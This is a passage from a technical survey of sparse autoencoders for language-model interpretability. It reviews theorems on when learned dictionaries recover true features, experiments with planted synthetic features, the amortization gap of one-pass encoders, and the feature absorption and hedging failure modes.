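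In their proof, A is invertible, so some weighted sum of the activation's coordinates gives a feature's exact value on every input. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, this sum is nonzero on 1% of inputs, while a sum that mixes two features is nonzero on about 2%. The true features are therefore the sparsest weighted sums. The argument does not carry over to superposition, because with more features than dimensions, not every feature can have a weighted sum (a linear probe) that recovers it without interference.

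Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow superposition and do not assume that the number of features is known. They also make no assumption about probabilities. Instead, they require the following of the data:

- Each activation contains at most a constant number of features, with non-negative values.
- A feature's average value, when it is present, is not close to zero.
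- Different directions are nearly perpendicular.
- Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any given second feature is far below 1/√m.

Any other dictionary that meets the same conditions then has at least as many directions, and they fall into groups whose weighted sums are close to the true directions. So such a dictionary can split a feature like "this text is in French" into several narrower ones, but it cannot mix unrelated features.

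With 16,384 features, the limit on co-occurrence, 1/√m, is only about 0.8%. A feature present on 5% of inputs exceeds this even if it is independent of every other feature, because it accompanies each of them 5% of the time. A parent feature that is always present with its child has a co-occurrence of 100%. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, Chen and colleagues found that the share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

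A recent theorem compares the truth with rivals of other sizes. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, consider dictionaries with non-negative k-sparse values that satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property for 2k features. This means that no combination of up to 2k directions comes close to cancelling. If the true dictionary has m directions and uses at most k per input, no other exact dictionary of this type can

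- have the same m and the same k,
- use fewer than k directions per input, or
- have fewer than m directions, unless it uses at least 2k on some input.

With the benchmark's numbers, a rival with 16,383 directions would need at least 68 of them on some input, instead of 34. The theorem does not rule out rivals that have more than m directions and use at least k per input.

To prove the third point, Peng and colleagues link each true direction to the rival directions needed to rebuild it. They use Hall's theorem, a result about pairing up two groups, to show that each true direction can be paired with its own rival direction if the rival uses fewer than 2k directions per input. The rival must therefore have at least m directions.

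This theorem again requires every set of k features to occur. The values within each set must also be varied enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. When k is at least 2, a finite dataset can only approximate this condition, because its points always lie on a finite number of lines.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, reduce these demands by asking instead whether two training runs on the same data give the same answer. They require the restricted isometry property only for the combined features of pairs of inputs that occur in the data, which one can measure on a trained autoencoder. If the data also combine features in sufficiently varied ways, the values are nearly the same across runs. They also prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can use the same directions and reconstruct equally well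 but activate different latents. Disagreement between runs shows that at least one has not found the true features, but two runs can also agree because both made the same mistake.

### Whether the loss is lowest at the true directions

A sparse autoencoder minimizes a loss, and the solution with the lowest loss may not be the sparsest exact explanation. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* analyzes a simplified autoencoder with no bias or L1 penalty that uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. According to the paper's main theorem, the true directions minimize the reconstruction error if the overlapping ones form opposite pairs or polygons. The latent values are then σ(AᵀAz), which with a ReLU means taking inner products and setting negative results to zero.

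Two numerical examples show how this rule changes the values. In the first, the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the features have values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third features nearly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which was the strongest, now appears weaker than the first. The second example uses the triangle of directions with values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The latents are 0.3, 0 and 0, so two of the three features are lost.

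In both examples, the dictionary is correct and only the values are wrong, so a score based on cosines would be perfect. Both also have three features present in two dimensions, which is too many for any method to recover the true values. In the first, the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation as the true ones, with fewer features. In the second, the sparsest non-negative values that explain the activation are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so a better encoder would find these instead of the true ones.

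The theorem does not hold as generally as its wording suggests. Four latents that point along the positive and negative directions of the two axes rebuild every point in the plane exactly, because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. The triangle's true directions leave an error in the second example, so they do not minimize the reconstruction error when four latents are available. By the same construction, 2d latents can rebuild any activation in d dimensions, whatever the features are. Sparse autoencoders usually have more latents than this, so a loss without any limit on activity does not favor the true directions.

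The paper's positive result is for extreme sparsity, where the chance that two features are present together goes to zero. In that limit, the true directions are optimal and all values are exact if no two directions have a positive inner product. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can meet that condition, which is 1,536 in the benchmark's 768 dimensions. The paper also gives a uniqueness result for when there are as many latents as features, but this again needs some limit on latent activity. For example, suppose four features point along the positive and negative axes of a plane, and the four latents are rotated by 45 degrees. Each feature now activates two latents at about 0.71, and the reconstruction is still perfect. An L1 penalty would rule out the rotated version because its latent values add up to 1.41 instead of 1. TopK with one active latent would also rule it out.

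Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, analyze a loss that does include a penalty. For a candidate dictionary B, it is the average over all activations of

min over z′ of ½‖x − Bz′‖² + λ(|z′₁| + … + |z′ₘ|).

This loss uses the best possible values z′ for each activation, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to compute them in one step. With high probability, the loss has a local minimum near the true dictionary, and when there is no noise, the distance between the two shrinks as λ shrinks. The result also holds with a small amount of noise and some outliers, which are activations unrelated to the planted features.

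The main condition, on cumulative coherence, is that the absolute cosines between any direction and any k others must add up to at most ¼. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.029, so even for a typical set of 34 the sum is near 1, about four times the limit. A sample count of order d·m³ is sufficient, which is about 3 × 10¹⁵ for the benchmark if the unknown constant is one. The theorem also limits the number of features to about d², though Gribonval and colleagues think this limit comes from their method of proof.

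A local minimum is useful only if training starts close enough to reach it. *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning in the presence of noise* (2012), the first draft of this work, describes extending the local results to global ones as an open challenge, because the loss is not convex.

Peng and colleagues prove a result about dictionaries whose loss is close to the global optimum, in a situation that is realistic for language models: the dictionary has too few directions for all the features. Number the features from most to least frequent, and let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is present. For a dictionary with r directions, the tail

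T(r) = pᵣ₊₁ + pᵣ₊₂ + … + pₘ

is the expected number of features per input that are not among the r most frequent. If the reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible, the dictionary recovers every feature with

pᵢ ≥ C·T(r),

where the constant C does not depend on r or m. Recovery here means both that some learned direction has a high cosine with aᵢ and that some latent, with a suitable threshold, has a high F1 score for the feature. As the dictionary grows, the tail shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer features.

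The theorem assumes that exactly k features are present on each input and that the learned dictionary also uses k. It also assumes that no feature always appears alongside another and that the values are well spread for each set of features. The proof resembles that of Hillar and Sommer. If the learned dictionary approximates all activations built from one set of true features, some set of learned directions must span almost the same subspace as those features. The overlaps of several such subspaces then isolate single features.

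The guarantee covers few features. If frequencies fall off as 1/i², the theorem guarantees that a dictionary of r directions recovers at least about √(r/C) features, which is 64 for r = 4,096 even if C is 1. If frequencies fall off as 1/i and there are 16,384 features, the probabilities of those after the first 4,096 add up to about 1.4 times the probability of the most frequent feature. The theorem then guarantees nothing unless C is below about 0.7. The bound is probably loose, because Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of features in simulations, and using a somewhat wrong k did little harm.

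They also treat features that nest. In their model, each parent feature has two children, of which exactly one is present at a time, and the parent is present whenever a child is. The directions are no longer unique in this case. If feature j is a child of feature i, then for any λ ≥ 0

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ).

The right-hand side uses a different direction for the child but is just as sparse, because the parent is already present. This is another case of the non-uniqueness of AM, and sparsity does not rule out this M. But the same latents fire on the same inputs on both sides. The theorem for nested features therefore guarantees a high F1 score for the parent and children if the family is frequent enough, but it does not guarantee particular directions. An experiment on such data that scores only cosines could count a correct latent as a failure.

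Peng and colleagues proved the final versions of these theorems with AI, and the proof checker Lean has verified them. They also tested the theorems' predictions on two text-embedding models. The theorems assume a nearly optimal dictionary but don't provide a method for obtaining one.

### Whether training gets there

Some methods for finding the dictionary are proven to succeed. Spielman and colleagues turn their uniqueness argument into an algorithm that searches for sparse weighted sums of the coordinates by minimizing the sum of absolute values across the dataset. This minimization is a linear program. With m features in m dimensions, the algorithm works for up to order √m active features, given order m² log² m samples. Beyond about √(m log m) active features, algorithms of this kind fail with high probability. Adamczak (2016), in *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm*,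 proved that a version of the algorithm succeeds with order m log m samples, the same order that uniqueness requires.

For superposition, *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) gives an algorithm that groups the activations before looking for directions.

1. It takes the inner product of every pair of activations. If they have no feature in common, the result is very probably below ½ in size, because the overlaps are small and have mixed signs. A larger result therefore indicates a shared feature.
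2. It links these pairs in a graph and looks for large clusters. Each cluster consists of the activations that contain one particular feature, and an activation with k features belongs to k clusters.
3. Within a cluster, the activations vary most along the direction of the shared feature, so the direction of greatest variance is a first estimate.
4. It alternates between estimating values and updating directions until the result is accurate.

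The algorithm runs in polynomial time and still works with Gaussian noise, though it then needs more samples. It requires that any three features occur together at most a constant factor more often than chance would predict. The number of active features can be at most a small constant times the smaller of m^(2/5) and 1/(μ log d), where μ is the coherence. For the benchmark, the first value is about 49, but the second is at most about 1 because the coherence is at least 0.15. The sample size would be less of a problem. With constants set to one, the formula gives about 190 million samples, far fewer than the billions of activations researchers use to train large sparse autoencoders.

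The values in this model average zero, so each feature is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive latent values, so they would need two latents with opposite directions for such a feature. The method also differs greatly from how people train autoencoders, which is to start with random directions and adjust them all by gradient descent.

Chen and colleagues prove that a modified form of this training recovers every feature when the data meet the conditions listed earlier and the feature directions have independent Gaussian entries. In this version, each latent uses one direction for both encoding and decoding, and only these directions change during training. All latents have the same fixed negative bias, and a smooth function replaces the ReLU. The output is scaled down almost to zero, so the reconstruction is too small to affect the updates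 and each latent learns independently of the others.

1. If there are enough latents with random starting directions, every feature has at least one latent that begins unusually close to it and less close to the other features.
2. The negative bias makes this latent fire only on activations that fit its direction well, so inputs with its feature are overrepresented among them.
3. Each update moves the latent towards a weighted sum of the activations on which it fired. The shared feature contributes the same direction each time, while the other features contribute many different ones.
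4. After a constant number of updates, the cosine with the true direction approaches 1 as the problem size grows.

The first step needs a very large number of latents. If a latent fires on a share p of the inputs, and each input has s features of equal strength, the requirement is roughly

number of latents ≥ m·(1/p)ˢ.

For three active features and p = 1%, that is a million latents per feature. For the benchmark's 34 active features, it would be more than 10⁷⁵, even at the highest firing rate the theorem permits. In simulations without the scaling-down, Chen and colleagues recovered the features with only a few latents per feature. Once one latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction removes that feature from the remaining error, and other latents move elsewhere. The proof cannot account for this interaction because the modification removes it.

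The theorem also requires all features to be about equally common, up to a factor that grows slowly with m. Chen and colleagues developed a variant of the method for language models. It divides the latents into groups and adjusts their biases so that each group fires at a different rate. This variant recovered rarer features better in their simulations, but the proof covers only a single group with a fixed bias.

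To find the step at which ordinary sparse autoencoders fail on planted data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the learned dictionary but replaced the encoder with the iterative algorithm FISTA. This still performed worse than FISTA with the true directions, because many of the learned directions were far from the true ones. A classical method that alternates between running FISTA and updating the dictionary learned better directions when there were few features, but it also failed when there were many. The main obstacle in these experiments was therefore learning the directions.

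### What each theorem assumes

All of these theorems assume that activations are linear sums with one fixed direction per feature, and only two of those in the table allow noise. None of them covers a standard L1 or TopK autoencoder that starts from random directions and is trained on superposed data with dozens of active features of unequal frequency. The evidence that such autoencoders can recover planted features is therefore experimental. In the table, μ is the coherence, and "none" under noise means the theorem requires noise-free data.

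| Theorem | What it establishes | Linear sum, one direction per feature | Active features | Overlap of directions | Variety of combinations | Role of k | Dictionary size | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer | Unique explanation | Yes | At most k | Spark above 2k | Every set of k features, k + 1 times | Rivals may use at most k | m | None |
| Spielman and colleagues | Unique explanation, and an algorithm | Yes | Up to order √m for the algorithm | A invertible | Features independent | Not needed | m = d | None |
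| Arora and colleagues | An algorithm that succeeds | Yes | Up to order 1/(μ log d) and m^(2/5) | Low coherence | Triples not much more common than by chance | Affects sample size | m, may exceed d | Gaussian |
| Gribonval and colleagues | Local minimum of an L1 loss | Yes | k | Cumulative coherence at most ¼ | Random sets of k features | Not in the loss | m, up to about d² | Small noise, some outliers |
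| Chen and colleagues, uniqueness | Unique explanation, apart from splitting | Yes | A constant number | Nearly perpendicular | Co-occurrence far below 1/√m | Constant bound | Unknown | None |
| Chen and colleagues, training | Modified training succeeds | Yes | A constant number | Random Gaussian directions | As above, with similar frequencies | Replaced by a fixed bias | Far more latents than features | None |
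| *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* | Optimum of the reconstruction loss | Yes | One at a time, in the limit | No positive inner products | Features independent | Not needed | At least m | None |
| Peng and colleagues, uniqueness | Unique efficient explanation | Yes | At most k | No near-cancellation among 2k directions | Every set of k features, with rich values | Smaller rivals need at least 2k | Rivals may differ in size | None |
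| Peng and colleagues, small dictionaries | Near-optimal dictionaries contain the most frequent features | Yes | Exactly k | No near-cancellation among 2k directions | No feature always accompanies another | Must be correct | Smaller than m | None |

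## Recovery of independent planted features

The easiest test for a sparse autoencoder is data in which features occur independently. Even on such data, results range from almost complete recovery to almost none.

### Twice as many features as dimensions

Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran one of the first such experiments in 2022. Its researchers did not know beforehand whether a sparse autoencoder would find the planted directions or others that reconstruct the data just as well. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with 5 features present on average and values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others. The researchers tried to make features occur together, but they agreed with a reader that their procedure had only correlated the features' probabilities. The presence of one feature did not depend on the presence of another.

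The autoencoder had 512 latents, a ReLU and an L1 penalty. It recovered almost all the planted directions when the penalty coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3. With a weaker penalty it reconstructed the data well from the wrong directions, and with a stronger one too few latents fired. Dictionary size mattered less. Dictionaries up to eight times the true size still contained nearly all of the planted directions, although larger ones needed a stronger penalty.

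The researchers could judge these settings because they knew the true directions, which are unknown in a language model. They therefore looked for signs of good settings that don't depend on knowing them. One was the absence of dead latents, which never fire. The largest dictionary and strongest penalty without dead latents were 512 latents and a coefficient of 0.177, well inside the range that gave good recovery. Another sign was a range of penalties over which both parts of the loss hardly changed. The researchers also compared dictionaries of different sizes. These agreed most when the smaller one had the right size and penalty, because correct dictionaries contain the same directions, while incorrect ones can differ in many ways.

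The researchers then trained autoencoders on a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, and none of the signs was conclusive. Even a dictionary of 102,400 latents had no dead ones. The loss had no obvious best region, and the average nearest cosine between two dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4. The model might have had more than 100,000 features, as they very tentatively suggested, but noise or too little training data could also explain the results.

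Readers objected at the time that nobody had checked the assumptions behind the planted data against the distribution of real activations. They also thought two features per dimension was a very favorable ratio. The researchers agreed, and said that real networks probably have much stronger interference. Another reader proposed testing for false positives by training the autoencoder on data without many features, such as a mixture of a dozen Gaussian clusters, and checking whether it still finds many.

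The planted data were easy to decode, judging by the thresholds for basis pursuit. With twice as many directions as dimensions and non-negative values, someone who knew the directions could typically recover the active features as long as they numbered no more than 56% of the dimensions. That limit is about 143 features, and the experiment had only 5 active. Even a plain inner product with a feature's true direction would have worked well, because the interference had a standard deviation of only about 0.08, while the average value of a present feature was 0.5.

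### Thirty-two features per dimension

Korznikov and colleagues chose a much higher ratio of features to dimensions because autoencoders for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. They planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features present at a time and most values close to 1. They trained four autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match the number of planted features and the average number present.

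When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although each explained about 67% of the variance.

A score of 67% doesn't require any information about the planted features, because random directions can score higher. Suppose we divide 3,200 random directions, unrelated to the planted ones, into 20 blocks of 160. In the first block, the direction closest to the activation will have a cosine of about 0.26 with it, so subtracting its contribution removes about 7% of the activation's squared length. Repeating this on the remainder with each of the other blocks removes about 77% in total. A one-pass encoder cannot choose its latents this carefully, but the calculation shows that with so many directions per dimension, 20 latents can reconstruct most of any vector.

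Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit of 20 latents on every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions than an average of 20 does. If they are right, the limit helps even though it usually differs from the number of features present. That number has a standard deviation of about 4.5 across inputs, and only about one input in eleven contains exactly 20 features.

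In a second setting, feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 316,000 inputs to 1 in 16, again with an average of about 20 features per input. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. All four recovered almost only the most frequent features.

These percentages count every feature equally, however rare. If an autoencoder recovered exactly the most frequent 43% of features, the rest would account for only about 1.4% of all feature occurrences under this frequency distribution, so learning them would lower the training loss only slightly. Rarity is a much weaker explanation for what the other three designs miss. An autoencoder that recovers only the most frequent 8% misses features that account for about 45% of all occurrences, including some that are present on more than 2% of inputs.

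### Whether the values can be read at all

Korznikov and colleagues present their data as a simplified test and argue that more realistic data would only be harder. But their data may be harder than a language model's activations in one respect, because they may have too few dimensions for the features to be recovered. With its unknown constant set to one, the compressed sensing rule k log(m/k) gives a requirement of about 102 dimensions, and the data have 100. This is too close to show whether 100 is enough, because the constant could easily be larger.

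The Donoho–Tanner threshold has no unknown constant. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, tested it on almost three million problems and found that it also holds closely for many kinds of non-Gaussian matrices. The threshold depends on the numbers of directions, dimensions and active features, but not on the size of the nonzero values. The curve for non-negative values applies here.

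The earlier approximation d = 2k log(m/d), which *Average Case Recovery Analysis of Tomographic Compressive Sensing* (2012) also uses, gives a ratio k/d of 0.144, or about 14 active features in 100 dimensions. Numerically evaluating the exact curve for non-negative values gives about 0.164, or 16 features. The data have 20 active features on average, so basis pursuit would typically fail to recover them, even with all 3,200 directions known.

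At this size, the boundary between success and failure is gradual. Donoho and Tanner found that it narrows only with the square root of the problem size, so in 100 dimensions some inputs just above the threshold will succeed and some just below it will fail. About 22% of the inputs contain 16 features or fewer. The other inputs still contain enough information to recover the true values, because with random directions in 100 dimensions the sparsest explanation is unique for up to 50 active features. But finding 20 features by direct search would mean checking about 5 × 10⁵¹ sets.

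A language model might well be below the threshold, unlike the planted data. Korznikov and colleagues studied a layer of Gemma-2-2B whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, and they trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents, which is again 32 per dimension. The threshold at this size is about 378 active features, and their autoencoders used between 80 and 320 latents per input. If the model's true features are as numerous and as sparse as these latents, basis pursuit with the true directions would typically succeed. The planted data have the same ratio of features to dimensions, but the number of active features is 20% of the number of dimensions, compared with 3 to 14% for the autoencoders' latents.

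TopK still found the directions, which is possible because the threshold applies to reading a single input, while training combines information from many inputs. An encoder could read a single activation by taking its inner product with each true direction and keeping the 20 largest results. If all present features have value 1, the interference on each reading has a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the 20 largest readings will include only about 7 present features and 13 absent ones.

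When a latent with this encoder fires, its feature is present only about a third of the time, compared with 0.6% of all inputs. Training can therefore move the latent towards the true direction, by the same averaging as in the proof by Chen and colleagues.

TopK's 99.9% therefore shows that these data contain enough information to determine the directions and that ordinary training can find them, so the data do not explain why the other three designs failed. The score does not measure whether TopK's latents fire at the right times. By the estimate above, precision, recall and F1 would all be about a third, although a trained encoder might do somewhat better. Korznikov and colleagues consider TopK's advantage an artifact of the simplified data, since on language model activations TopK did little better than versions with frozen random parts.

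### Wrong directions or a weak encoder

An autoencoder can fail because it has learned the wrong directions or because its encoder computes the wrong values for the right ones. The second failure is called the amortization gap. Basis pursuit and FISTA solve a new optimization problem for every input. An autoencoder amortizes this computation by training one encoder and reusing it for all inputs, and the gap is the resulting loss of quality. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return the best sparse values for every activation.

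Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the two problems by replacing the encoder with FISTA, as described earlier. In most of these experiments, 10 features were present at a time, with values between 0 and 1. To test unseen combinations, they had feature 1 appear only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half in the test. Their comparison also includes the classical method of alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates.

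Their MCC differs from the one defined earlier. It uses the correlation between latent values and feature values across inputs instead of the cosine between directions, so it drops if either the directions or the encoder is bad.

With the true directions, FISTA reached an MCC of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations at every scale from 50 to 10,000 features, and at least 0.83 on unseen ones, so the feature values were recoverable. Most autoencoders scored between about 0.15 and 0.4, and replacing their encoder with FISTA hardly helped. Tuning FISTA's penalty helped a little more. With 5,000 features, it raised the MCC of some autoencoders from about 0.25 to 0.4 at best, compared with about 0.95 for the true directions.

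The table shows how the results changed with scale. Precision is the share of firing latents whose matched feature was present.

| Measure | 100 features | 5,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| MCC, FISTA with true directions | at least 0.95 | at least 0.95 |
| MCC, alternating method | about 0.98 | similar to the autoencoders |
| Average cosine, alternating method | above 0.9 | about 0.25 |
| Average cosine, TopK | 0.93 | 0.2 to 0.35 |
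| Precision, TopK | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Precision, ReLU | about 0.1 | 0.009 |

With 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders fired about 90% of their latents on each input. Their precision was 0.1, the same as firing every latent would give, since 10 of the 100 features are present. With 5,000 features, the ReLU autoencoder fired about 120 latents per input, and about one was correct. The learned vectors had the right lengths, and correcting the lengths further did not raise the MCC, so the errors were in the vectors' directions.

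Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the main open problem is learning dictionaries at scale. For ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders with 100 features, there is good evidence that the problem lies in the directions they learn. The alternating method improved from about 0.5 to 0.98 between 100 and 1,000 training inputs, while the ReLU autoencoder was still at 0.35 to 0.45 with 100,000, so a shortage of data is not the reason. JumpReLU got worse with more data, falling from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

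The evidence at larger scales is weaker. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used only 5,000 training inputs to compare scales. With 10,000 features and 10 present at a time, each feature occurs about five times. Even in the simpler setting of Spielman and colleagues, without superposition, recovering m features takes on the order of m log m samples, which is about 92,000 for 10,000 features if the constant is one. The alternating method's MCC of about 0.3 at this scale may therefore be due to too little data rather than a limit of the method. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the amount of data only with 100 features, so their experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

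TopK is also an exception at small scale. With 100 features, its directions were nearly right, and FISTA used them to reach an MCC of about 0.87, even on unseen combinations. In the experiment that varied the amount of data, the complete TopK autoencoder stayed between about 0.35 and 0.45. These figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that TopK's encoder was a bigger problem here than its directions, as in the estimate for the data of Korznikov and colleagues. It is unclear whether this continues at larger scales, because the paper's text reports that TopK's advantage disappears, but one figure caption gives it an average cosine above 0.9 throughout. The table follows the text.

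### What a one-pass encoder cannot do

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that an encoder made of one matrix and a function that acts on each number separately cannot recover all the feature values exactly, even though compressed sensing can. Some amortization gap is therefore unavoidable for such an encoder. The theorem applies when there are more features than dimensions, at least two features can be present together, and the feature directions satisfy the restricted isometry property.

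A short argument shows why this is true for a ReLU encoder. Let e₁ be the row of the encoder matrix that reads feature 1, and suppose that features 1 and 2 are both present. Apart from a constant bias, the reading is

z₁⟨e₁, a₁⟩ + z₂⟨e₁, a₂⟩.

A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged, so its output can equal z₁ for all values of z₂ only if e₁ is perpendicular to a₂. The same applies to every other feature that can accompany feature 1. But when there are more features than dimensions, the other directions usually span the whole space, and no nonzero row is perpendicular to all of them. This problem does not arise when only one non-negative feature is present at a time, which is why a ReLU encoder could read the triangle of directions perfectly in the earlier example.

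The same argument applies to the values that JumpReLU and TopK pass through, because these also contain interference. The argument does not rule out an encoder that picks the right latents but gets their values slightly wrong. The theorem gives no minimum size for the error, so finding out how much the gap matters again requires experiments.

O'Neill and colleagues tested encoders on 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 present at a time. They first trained the encoders directly on the true feature values, so the directions did not have to be learned. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than a one-pass encoder. The difference was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 present. They then fixed the dictionary to the true directions and trained only the encoder. The encoder with a hidden layer was again better, by nearly 10%, but optimizing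 the feature values separately for each input gave the best results.

When a method has to learn both directions and values, as it usually does, improving the encoder after training made little difference, which agrees with Barin-Pacela and colleagues. Sparse coding, which also solves for each input's values during training, scored over 10% higher than the autoencoder on values and about 10% higher on directions. The encoder with a hidden layer also improved directions by about 10%, but improved values only slightly.

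Part of sparse coding's lead may have causes other than the amortization gap. O'Neill and colleagues drew the feature values from a normal distribution, so half of them are negative, and a ReLU latent cannot output a negative number. The smaller setting is also difficult in itself. It has 3 active features in 8 dimensions, which is almost exactly at the threshold for values of either sign, where the number of active features is 38% of the number of dimensions. The larger setting is well within its threshold of about 49 active features, so sparse coding's lead there is better evidence of an amortization gap. O'Neill and colleagues did not test TopK or JumpReLU.

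Their results also complicate the conclusion that the directions, not the encoder, are at fault. During training, each direction changes according to the inputs on which its latent fires. If the encoder often fires the wrong latents, the directions learn from the wrong inputs. A weak encoder can therefore cause bad directions, and replacing it after training does not repair them. The swap by Barin-Pacela and colleagues identifies the faulty part of the finished autoencoder but not the cause of the fault. The alternating method, which uses a better way of reading values throughout training, learned better directions with 100 features, but it also updates the directions differently.

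A stronger encoder can fail when features occur in new combinations. In an example with three features in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained an autoencoder on inputs that contained features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3. With an added layer of 256 units, the encoder identified these pairs almost perfectly, but it encoded every input with features 1 and 3 as one of the familiar pairs. FISTA does not have this problem because it uses only the feature directions and the current input, not the combinations that were common in training.

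## Recovery of planted features that occur together or nest

Most of the planted features described so far occurred independently of one another, but features of text rarely do. A word that refers to a dog also refers to an animal, so a feature for dogs would occur only when a feature for animals does. Such features are nested, with the general one as the parent and the specific one as the child. Other features occur together more or less often than they would by chance. In all these cases, a sparse autoencoder can reach a lower loss with a wrong dictionary than with the true one.

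### Absorption

Suppose a parent feature is present on 40% of inputs and its child on 10%, always together with the parent. Both have value 1 when present, and their directions a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular. The true dictionary has one latent for each feature. An alternative dictionary also has two latents, but one has the merged direction a₁ + a₂ and fires when both features are present. The other has direction a₁ and fires only when the parent is present without the child.

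| Input | Share of inputs | Latents firing, true dictionary | Latents firing, merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so the sparser, merged one scores better on an objective that rewards sparsity. An ordinary ReLU encoder can implement the merged dictionary. Its first latent takes the inner product of the activation with a₁ − a₂, which is 1 when only the parent is present and 0 when both features are.

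Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this absorption in *A is for Absorption*, because the child's latent absorbs the parent's direction. In their example from the language model Gemma-2-2B, one latent fired on most words that start with S but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead.

In the example with 40% and 10%, explained variance is perfect. The parent's latent has the right direction but misses a quarter of the parent's appearances, so its F1 is 0.86. The child's latent fires exactly when the child is present, but its cosine with a₂ is only 0.71, so the child would count as missed under a cutoff of 0.8.

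Training can reach the merged dictionary gradually. Let the parent's latent read a₁ − δa₂ and give the child's latent the direction a₂ + δa₁, where δ runs from 0 (the true dictionary) to 1 (the merged one). When both features are present, the parent's latent fires at 1 − δ and the child's latent supplies the missing δa₁. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, while the average sum of latent values is

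0.3 + 0.1(2 − δ) = 0.5 − 0.1δ.

Every small step towards absorption therefore lowers the L1 penalty. Many autoencoders fix the length of their dictionary directions at one, which makes this reduction smaller. The merged latent then has to fire at √2 instead of 1, but the sum still falls from 0.5 to 0.44.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues planted four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. One was present on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. An autoencoder with four latents recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, still on 5% of inputs, its latent absorbed the common feature's direction. The autoencoder still recovered the other two features perfectly.

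Absorption can also be partial. In another version of the experiment, the parent's value varied across inputs. With the child at 1, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 when the parent was at 1, at 0.12 when the parent was at 0.9, and not at all when the parent was at 0.75. These numbers fit a child latent that always supplies about 0.78 of the parent's direction and a parent latent that adds the rest. Absorption can also occur without perfect nesting. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent still fired at only 0.67 when both were present.

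BatchTopK has no L1 penalty, but it also showed absorption. That test used 12 features and an L0 of 2. Based on the frequencies given, an average of 2.14 features were present, slightly more than the autoencoder could represent. Absorption lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit.

With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the children can disappear into the parent instead. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this pays. Suppose each active latent costs λ, and k children of one parent are present, each of which differs from a shared family direction by a remainder of length α. If the remainders are perpendicular, a single latent for the family costs λ and leaves a squared error of kα². Separate latents cost kλ and leave no error. The single latent is cheaper when

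λ > α²k/(k − 1).

In 30 synthetic settings, the switch always happened within 15% of this value.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption occurs when the dictionary has enough latents for both features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied a dictionary with too few. They planted two features with perpendicular directions and trained an autoencoder with a single latent. Ideally, the latent would represent only one feature, but it often mixed in some of the other, which they call hedging.

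The cause is the reconstruction error. Suppose the latent fires at value 1 exactly when feature 1 is present. It has no means of showing whether feature 2 is present, but the error is lower if the reconstruction contains the expected amount of feature 2. When the latent is silent, the autoencoder's constant vector c can supply this amount, which is P(2 | not 1). When the latent fires, the expected amount is P(2 | 1), so the latent's direction should contain the difference:

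share of a₂ mixed in = P(2 | 1) − P(2 | not 1).

This formula predicts the sign of the mixing in all four of their cases.

| Relation between the features | P(2 given 1) | P(2 given not 1) | Predicted share | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1 only |
| Feature 2 nested in feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Feature 1 plus about ¼ of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Some of feature 2, unless the L1 penalty was strong |
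| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A negative amount of feature 2 |

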